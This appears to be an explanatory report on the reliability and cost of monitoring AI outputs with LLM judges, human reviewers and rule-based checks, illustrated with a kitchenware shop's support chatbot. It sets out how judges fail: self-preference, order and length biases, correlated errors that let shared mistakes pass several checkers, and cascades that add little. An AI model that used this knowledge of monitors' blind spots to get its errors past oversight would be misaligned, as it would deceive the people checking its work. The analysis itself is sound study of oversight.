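*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) lists the biases that earlier studies had found in LLM judges, including sensitivity to the order, length and formatting of answers, and a preference for the judge's own writing. Order matters only when a judge compares two outputs, and swapping them reveals this bias. Length can also affect the grade of a single output. The shop could test for this by adding empty phrases to some good summaries and checking whether their grades rise.

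Many judge prompts include instructions against these biases. A template in *TrustJudge* (2025) tells the judge to ignore the order and length of the responses and not to favour particular assistants' names. Such an instruction is easy to add, but the shop should still run the padding test.

Hiding which model wrote an answer would not remove a judge's preference for models similar to itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine judges mark answers to difficult questions without an answer key. A large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the questions, with 41 percent to the Llama model's 51 percent. Across all nine judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's own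 received higher marks, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that language models acting as judges often failed to follow a supplied answer when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. Many shops allow 30 days for returns, so a judge might accept "30 days" even when its prompt includes the shop's own 60-day rule. The experiment used deliberately swapped answers to factual questions, so it does not show how often this would happen with a returns policy.

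The judge of the student chatbot was too lenient on correctness, but on six of Rao and Callison-Burch's seven sets with graded scales, every LLM judge gave lower marks than people did on average.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Catalini and colleagues' warning about false confidence depends on how often a judge shares the errors of the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent for random choices among the wrong answers. On a second collection, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Some agreement is to be expected, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others.

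Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points in the first collection and 7 in the second. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when the models came from different companies. Goel and colleagues used a different measure and also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

Kim and colleagues then used the best model from each company as a judge that marked other models' answers by comparing them with its own. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers correct whenever they matched its own.

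Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how many errors pass two checkers. If the checkers accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of all false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose one checker accepts 10 percent of false claims and another accepts 5 percent. Out of 1,000 false claims, five would get past both checkers if their errors were independent, and about 25 would if their errors had a correlation of 0.3. The most that could get past both is 50, which would happen if the first checker accepted every false claim that the second did.

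Using judges from several companies helps less than one might hope, because their errors often overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, a task much like checking a summary against a message. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. By a standard formula, nine such judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8 percent of the time. People disagree about many of the items, so the judges might share fewer errors on plainer text. At Luna's prices, nine judges would cost about eight times as much as the reply they were checking.

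A cascade of judges has the same weakness. Rao and Callison-Burch found that 96 percent of the LLM judges' verdicts matched Jev's answer on the errors Jev was most confident about, compared with about 50 percent if their errors had been independent. The human grade may be debatable in some of these cases. But passing Jev's doubtful verdicts to an LLM judge raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, so such a cascade mainly saves money.

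The risk is greatest when a model checks its own work from memory. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much accuracy improved if they kept only the answers a judge had accepted. The improvement was smallest when a model judged its own answers and largest when the judge came from another model family. More capable models were also more likely to accept a wrong answer from themselves or a closely related model. Lu and colleagues suggest that recent models gain little from checking their answers afterwards because they already check themselves while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of one family's outputs.

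Gorbett and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from pairing models from different families. They tested 15 open models on true and false statements, using probes to read the models' judgments. Pairing across families reduced the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. It ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so a shop would learn more from testing a particular pair on its own data than from knowing that the two models come from different companies.

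### When checking is easier than writing

A judge that shares a model's weaknesses is less of a problem if checking an answer takes fewer abilities than producing it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the example of factorisation in *Variation in Verification*. Finding a number's prime factors is hard, but multiplying them to check the answer is easy. In their experiments on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, however, judges found the errors of strong models harder to detect than those of weak ones, and in some cases GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a judge than a small open model.

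The advantage of checking an answer over supplying one is disputed for questions of fact. Someone who doesn't know when a museum opened can't check the date from memory any better than they can supply it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier experiment that found no advantage to checking on one set of factual questions, but argues that the advantage exists for facts too.

The judge in the frying pan case only has to compare two numbers and doesn't have to remember anything, while the drafting model had to understand the question, find the rule that applied to this order and write a polite answer. Selvam and Ghosh's results support this argument. When models had the original passages, they caught planted errors in their own answers almost as often as other models did, and the difference of half a percentage point could easily be chance.

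However, those errors came from the altered passages, while the judges read the correct passages. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about mistakes that come from a model's own way of reading, such as a misread returns policy.

One precaution is to make the judge reach its own answer first. *GRACE* (2026), a project on legal reasoning, required its judge to work through the statute before reading the conclusion of the answer it was grading, and used a judge from a different model family. The shop could have the judge work out the return period from the policy and the order record before showing it the reply. This would be more reliable if the judge had a tool, such as one for looking up the order itself.

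### Checks that need no judge

Once software can look up the right return period, it can also compare the two numbers without a language model. Several other cheap checks work on the output or on what people do with it:

| Check | Failures it catches | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Format validation | Missing fields, invented categories, unreadable output | A valid entry that is wrong |
| Database lookup | Order numbers that don't exist, wrong prices or return periods | Errors in the database, and anything it doesn't record |
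| Quotation matching | Invented quotations | A real quotation that doesn't support the conclusion |
| Agreement between two runs | Guesses and random slips | Mistakes the model repeats |
| Complaints | Errors that people notice and care about | Errors that people believe |
| Undo and correction rates | Errors that someone has to fix before continuing | Errors in output that nobody uses |

Format validation often includes a retry. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a content moderation system in which the model must answer with one of four numbers. Software rejects any other answer and asks again up to three times. This check ensures that an accepted answer is usable but doesn't make it more likely to be right. *GRACE* similarly notes that matching a quotation to the source text proves the quotation is real but doesn't test the reasoning based on it.

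Running the model twice doubles the cost, adding $0.0002 for the frying pan reply. If the model gave the wrong period at random in 1 percent of runs, both runs would get it wrong in only 1 of 10,000 replies. But if the shop's instructions contain an old line about thirty days, both runs will probably repeat it.

In a more revealing test, Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of statements of which exactly one was true, such as "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same statement with "larger". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so researchers can count contradictions without knowing which statement is true. After correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, contradictions exposed 30 to 78 percent of the errors that two models shared, depending on the dataset. The rest were consistent mistakes, in which both models accepted the false statement and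 rejected the true one.

Correction rates are especially useful for sorting messages. An agent who receives a message meant for another team has to move it, so each move provides a human label without extra work. If the shop sorts 10,000 messages a day and agents normally move 100 of them, an update that doubles the error rate will be obvious by evening. Colour tags produce no such signal, because a shopper who filters by black never sees a black apron tagged as another colour and so can't correct it.

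### People and models moderating the same videos

Few studies report both the cost and the accuracy of human and model reviewers on the same material. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) does so for 1,500 social media videos. Reviewers had to find videos that certain advertisers would want to avoid, such as those showing drugs or military conflict. The F1 score in the table combines the share of such videos found with the share of flags that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.

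| Reviewer | F1 score | Total cost | Cost per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional reviewers | 0.98 | $974 | 65 cents |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.91 | $56 | 3.7 cents |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.91 | $28 | 1.8 cents |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.88 | $25 | 1.7 cents |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | $419 | 28 cents |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.86 | $459 | 31 cents |

These models are now well out of date, so the gap in accuracy may have narrowed. The comparison also somewhat favours the human reviewers. The researchers work for Zefr, an advertising safety company, and the reviewers' score comes from a senior colleague's check of a sample of their work, so reviewers who share that colleague's reading of the rules will score well.

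The models sometimes made the same mistake, as when all six classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content. All six also correctly classified a clip of a fictional serial killer that a human reviewer had misclassified, so people and models can sometimes correct each other.

Gemini 2.0 Flash found 98 percent of the risky videos, slightly more than the people did, but 16 percent of its flags were wrong. If it screened everything and people reviewed only the roughly 960 videos it flagged, the total cost would be about $680, a saving of 30 percent. The saving is modest because more than half of the videos were risky. If only one in a hundred were, and the model wrongly flagged the same share of safe videos, the cost would fall to about $285.

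Bachar and colleagues, most of them also at Zefr, send human reviewers the verdicts most likely to be wrong. A small statistical model estimates the chance of error from the probabilities the language model gave to each possible answer and from its stated confidence. They put the cost of a review at 64 percent of the loss from a missed error, so by the break-even rule even a perfect reviewer is worth paying only for verdicts with more than a 64 percent chance of being wrong.

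Two of the four permitted answers in their system mean that the model can't decide, either because evidence is missing or because the rule is unclear. Cases with missing evidence go to a senior reviewer, and cases with an unclear rule prompt a change to the rules. If the shop's judge kept answering that the rule was unclear for questions about opened packaging, the shop would know which part of its returns policy to rewrite.

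## Price records for running a model and for checking it

Drafting the frying pan reply on Anthropic's smallest model would have cost about a fifth of a cent in October 2025. A year later, the same job on that model's successor cost about a fortieth of a cent. Some monitoring has become cheaper just as quickly. For example, the overhead of safety classifiers fell from about 24 percent to perhaps 1 percent. But for a small deployment, most of the cost of monitoring is set-up work and people's time, which don't get cheaper when tokens do.

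### How fast running costs fall

Estimates of the yearly fall in prices range from less than twofold to 900-fold, largely because researchers hold different things constant.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compiles 62 launch and list prices from seven developers and sorts them into three price classes. Prices halved every 1.10 years for models under $0.50 per million input tokens, every 1.55 years for models between $0.50 and $5, and every 3.59 years for more expensive models. These rates are equivalent to dividing the price by 1.9, 1.6 and 1.2 each year. The trends are rough, since time explains only 19 and 31 percent of the variation in the two cheaper classes and 3 percent in the most expensive.

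Sorting models by price also hides some of the largest cuts. GPT-5.6 Luna launched in Du's middle price class at $1 per million input tokens. OpenAI cut that price to $0.20 in July 2026, which moved the model to the cheapest class, so neither class would show the full drop.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, instead held ability constant by following the price per token of the cheapest model that could match a leading model's score on a test. Matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024, and the fitted trend fell 40-fold per year. Across six tests and several target scores, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold.

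The 900-fold figure appears to come from the price of matching GPT-4o on the same science questions, which fell from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 in December, roughly sixtyfold in seven months. The drop reaches 900-fold only if the trend continues for a full year. Epoch AI cautions that the fastest falls were the most recent and may not persist.

A price per token can also mislead if a newer model uses more tokens for the same job. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) therefore calculated the cost of running an entire test, multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer at the time. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. Using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, they estimated that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on the science questions and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics.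 The estimate for programming tasks was 4.7-fold, but it was based on so few models that the data are also consistent with no fall.

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) makes the simplest comparison, between OpenAI's 2020 price for GPT-3, $60 per million input tokens, and Luna's launch price of $1 in 2026. On average, the price fell by a factor of about 2 a year. If the series ends instead with GPT-6 Luna, released in September 2026 at $0.10, the average is a factor of about 2.8 a year.

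| Study | What stays the same | What the price buys | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du | Price class | A million input tokens | 1.2 to 1.9 times |
| *From BERT to Frontier Agents* | Only the company | A million input tokens | About 2 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Test score | A whole test | About 5 to 10 times |
| Epoch AI | Test score | A million tokens | 9 to 900 times |

The most relevant result for cheap uses of AI may come from Gundlach and colleagues, who split the science test into score ranges. The cost of reaching the highest range fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold. Tagging aprons is closer to the lower end. In Epoch AI's records, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a small Google model, cost $0.07 per million tokens in October 2024. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.20 per million at three input tokens for every output token, the mix that reproduces Epoch AI's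 prices. Luna is far better, but for a shop whose task the older model could handle, the lowest price per token has not fallen in two years.

The small models of the two largest American developers became much cheaper over the past year. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* listed the model at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens in October 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists that model's successor at $0.10 and $0.50, and recommends it for summarisation, classification and routing requests.

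The saving on a real job is smaller than tenfold. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, found that the new model splits the same text into about 1.25 times as many tokens, which reduces the saving to eightfold. Users also can't switch off the model's reasoning, so it may write many tokens they never see. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Haiku 5.5 is here*, puts the saving at nearly 75 percent, which is consistent with the new model using about 2.5 times as many tokens per job.

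### Why the newest models cost more to run

Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the cost of running whichever model had the best score at the time. That cost rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while matching an existing score became 5 to 10 times cheaper.

The price of a given level of ability can fall while the price of the best available rises, because the best models get their extra points by doing more computation per question. Suppose last year's best model answered a hard question in 1,000 tokens at $10 per million, or one cent. This year a small model gives an equally good answer for a tenth of that price. A new leading model gets a few more questions right by reasoning for 20,000 tokens at $8 per million, so each answer costs 16 cents, 16 times as much as an answer from last year's best model. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about half of the progress on the science questions to higher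 spending of this kind.

Recent list prices fit this explanation, since leading models have become cheaper per token. Willison notes that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20 percent less than the models they replaced. But the number of tokens used varies greatly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis spent $13,129 to run its tests on Claude Fable 5.1 and $1,336 on the cheapest of the 14 models in the same chart.

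Gundlach and colleagues found that running the programming tests had come to cost thousands of dollars for some models, which they regard as a burden on small academic groups. Outside auditors who want to test the models firms use today therefore face rising costs, even though a business that needs only last year's ability pays less over time.

### What businesses paid in autumn 2026

Market indices track the average price customers pay for whatever they choose to buy. *LLM Token Expenditure Index* (Salas) describes a daily index from the firm Silicon Data as a weighted average across more than 400 models. The index fell below $1 per million tokens in October 2026, down 54 percent from its peak of $2.07 in late May, according to *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026).

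Ramp, which handles corporate spending, tracks what American businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. In September, *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Ramp's average had fallen from $1.15 in March to 68 cents. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), the November update from Ramp's lead economist, reports a 21 percent fall in a single month.

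These averages reflect both price cuts and changes in what customers buy. If half of all tokens come from a model at $10 per million and half from one at $0.10, the average is $5.05. If customers then move half of the expensive work to the cheap model, the average drops to about $2.58 without any price cut. Longer agent runs also lower the average because an agent rereads much of its earlier work at a discounted "cached" rate, as the co-founder of the model marketplace OpenRouter told Phillips. The run as a whole may still cost more.

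An index built differently can move the other way. The Grid's *Basket Unit Cost* (2026) stood at $5.11 per million tokens on 22 October, up 8.9 percent in a week. It uses public list prices and a fixed mix of input and output tokens. It weights models by how much customers spend on them, so expensive models count for more.

Prices may not keep falling. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the cost of renting AI chips rose during 2026 while token prices fell, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for customers. Providers can't keep cutting token prices forever while their chip costs rise. Google had already announced that the prices of two of its Gemini 4 models would double on 1 December.

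Work like the kitchenware shop's is growing. Customer support accounted for 13.3 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, up from 0.8 percent in June. Kharazian thinks customer service chatbots may be the reason, and expects businesses to favour cheap, fast models for such uses.

### The three parts of a monitoring bill

The average cost of monitoring one query has three parts:

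*F* / *N* + *s* × *m* × *t* + *e* × *r* × *w*

In the first part, *F* is the monthly cost of setting up and maintaining the monitor, and *N* is the number of queries that month. In the second, *s* is the share of queries that an LLM judge checks, *m* is the number of tokens it uses per check, and *t* is the average price per token. In the third, *e* is the share of queries that go to a person, *r* is the time each review takes, and *w* is the reviewer's hourly cost. Only the second part includes a token price, which fits the contrast Catalini and colleagues draw between computing power and human time.

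Suppose a shop spends $500 a month on set-up and has Luna check every reply. The judge reads 1,500 tokens and writes 300, including its reasoning and a quotation from the policy, for $0.0003. It sends one reply in 200 to an agent, who takes 30 seconds at $50 an hour. The table compares this shop, which handles 10,000 queries a month, with a company that has the same costs but handles 100 million:

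| Cost per query | 10,000 queries a month | 100 million queries a month |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | $0.05 | $0.000005 |
| LLM judge | $0.0003 | $0.0003 |
| Human review | $0.0021 | $0.0021 |
| Total | $0.0524 | $0.0024 |
| Saving if tokens become ten times cheaper | 0.5% | 11% |

The shop pays about $524 a month, including $3 for the judge, so even a free judge would hardly change the total. The large company pays about $239,000, including $30,000 for the judge and $208,000 for the work of about 26 full-time reviewers. It would probably spend far more than $500 on set-up, but even $50,000 would add only $0.0005 per query.

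Set-up is the largest part of the cost of monitoring until volume reaches about 240,000 queries a month, when human review costs as much. Many small deployments will never reach that volume. Kharazian reports that the median firm in Ramp's data spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI. At that rate, a shop with 20 employees spends $326 a month on all its AI, which is less than the cost of setting up monitoring for this one use.

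Monitoring becomes more expensive relative to the replies as tokens get cheaper. At Luna's prices, the shop's monitoring costs about 260 times as much as the frying pan reply, and the large company's costs about 12 times as much. If all token prices fell tenfold, those ratios would rise to about 2,600 and 106. Neither firm would pay more, but a firm that budgets for monitoring as a fixed percentage of its AI bill could afford only a tenth as much of it.

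### What judges, reviewers and engineers cost

Several companies sell small judge models at almost the same price. For short prompts, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember cost the same per token as GPT-6 Luna. The amount of reasoning affects the cost more than the choice of company does. On the Artificial Analysis tests, Haiku cost about $0.04 per task at its low reasoning setting and $0.25 at its second-highest. If the shop can check replies after sending them, OpenAI's discounted rates halve the judge's cost to $0.00015.

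The price of human review has not shown a comparable downward trend. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of customer service representatives at a little over $20 an hour in May 2024. Benefits add roughly 40 percent, which brings the price of a 30-second review to about 24 cents, compared with 42 cents for the senior agent in Munigety's scenario. Outsourcing can be cheaper. In January 2023, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay the firm Sama $12.50 an hour for labelling harmful text, and that the Kenyan workers doing the work took home $2 an hour or less.

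At $12.50 an hour, each review costs about ten cents, and human review adds $0.0005 per query in the example. That is still more than the judge costs, and a firm can only save money once by switching to cheaper reviewers. An outside worker would also need the shop's policy and order records, and might miss things an experienced agent would notice.

The share of replies sent to a person can affect the cost more than the reviewer's wage does. The table's assumption of one in 200 is optimistic. The judge in the earlier statistical example flagged 6.5 percent of replies. Reviewing those at 42 cents each would cost 2.7 cents per query, 13 times the table's figure.

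Cheaper tokens can reduce the cost of human review by making a second AI check affordable. Rereading each flagged reply with GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's mid-priced model, would cost about $0.006, or $0.0004 averaged over all queries. If Sol dismissed four-fifths of the false alarms and none of the real errors, human review would cost about $0.016 less per query, roughly 40 times the cost of running Sol. Correlated errors would make the result worse, since Sol might also dismiss real errors that Luna had caught.

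The $500 for set-up would also go mostly on people. Labelling 300 replies to test the judge costs about $125, at 42 cents each. The median American software developer earns about $133,000 a year, or roughly $90 an hour with benefits, so the rest would pay for about four hours of a developer's time each month. That is enough to read alerts and adjust the judge's instructions, but not to investigate a difficult fault.

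Keeping the records costs very little, so a deployer saves almost nothing by deleting them. A request and its reply take up about five kilobytes, so 10,000 pairs fit in the free gigabyte that OpenAI includes with its file storage. Storing 100 million pairs there for a month would cost about $1,500, at $0.10 per gigabyte per day, but that service also makes files searchable by a model. Ordinary cloud storage would cost about $10, at around two cents per gigabyte per month.

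Falling token prices can add to the set-up work, because the savings often arrive with a new model that needs testing. When GPT-6 Luna replaced its predecessor, the price of the frying pan reply fell from $0.00044 to $0.0002, saving the shop $2.40 a month on 10,000 replies. Labelling 300 replies from the new model would cost as much as the shop would save in four years. The large company would save $24,000 a month and could easily afford the test. A small shop has good reason to keep the old model or, more worryingly, to switch without testing.

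### Ways to share or shrink the set-up cost

Sharing a monitor is the most direct way to reduce the fixed cost per query. Suppose the firm that sells the help-desk software spends $50,000 a month on a good monitor for 3,000 shops, each with 10,000 queries a month. Set-up then costs about $0.0017 per query, a thirtieth of what a shop would pay alone. The judge can read each shop's returns policy in its prompt, so the shops don't need identical rules. Someone still has to test whether the monitor works for unusual shops, and this cost grows with their number.

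Running a private monitor costs a small user more per query than a large one, because rented chips are billed by the hour even when idle. Patil, an engineer at the insurer GEICO, measured the cost of serving models on rented chips in *When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive*. At one to ten requests per second, idle time multiplied the cost per token by 2.5 to 24, and on a nearly idle chip by 36. The shop in the example receives one query every four minutes. Renting a chip at $2 an hour to run its own judge or probe would cost it $1,440 a month, or 14 cents per query. The company with 100 million queries a month receives about 39 a second and could keep its chips busy.

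Models can also do some of the set-up work. GPT-6.2 Astra could write 300 test cases, each the length of the judge's usual input and output, for about $7, while labelling real replies would cost $125. It could also vary the products, dates and phrasing more than a busy employee would. But the test cases would include only mistakes that the model can identify, and real customers may cause others. A person would still need to check some of the cases and compare them with live traffic, so the saving is likely to be well below the 94 percent difference between the two prices.

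AI can probably reduce the engineering time too. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, in a process led by people, rewrote some of the software that runs the model, which cut the cost of serving it by 20 percent. Writing a script that sends replies to a judge and counts its verdicts is much easier, though someone who knows the business still has to decide what makes a reply bad.

A provider can remove most of the set-up cost by including monitoring in its product. *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, a summer 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes an automatic reviewer that tries to block high-risk actions by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI moved the reviewer to Luna and expected it to cost about a tenth as much. Users don't have to build anything, so nearly the whole cost of the reviewer depends on token prices. But the reviewer looks for dangerous actions, so the shop would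 need the provider or the help-desk firm to offer something similar for wrong return periods.

### Longer runs and stronger judges

The judge's share of the bill grows when the work is longer or harder to assess. An agent that spends an hour sorting out a delivery problem might leave a record of 90,000 tokens. Reading it with Luna would cost $0.009, 30 times the cost of checking the frying pan reply. Some per-token prices also rise once a prompt passes a certain length. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token for prompts above 100,000 tokens, so reading a 120,000-token record costs six cents, while reading a 99,000-token record costs just under one cent. Human reviewers also need more time for this work. If each review takes five minutes and one run in 200 goes to a person, human review adds two cents per run.

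A stronger judge raises the cost much faster. Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much per token as Luna, so checking each short reply with it would cost 2.4 cents even with no extra reasoning. For the company with 100 million queries, that is $2.4 million a month, more than ten times what it pays its human reviewers. Using the strong judge on a random one in 100 replies would cut the cost to $24,000 a month, but the cheap judge would still check the other 99.

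Whether monitoring gets cheaper or more expensive therefore depends on how capable the judge has to be. Comparing a return period with a policy takes the same ability every year, so the shop pays less as the price of that ability falls. Checking a leading model's legal analysis or long coding work may require a judge about as capable as the model that wrote it, especially since strong models' mistakes are harder for judges to detect. If the 3-fold to 18-fold yearly rise that Gundlach and colleagues measured continued, a firm that always used the newest model as its judge would pay more for each check every year.
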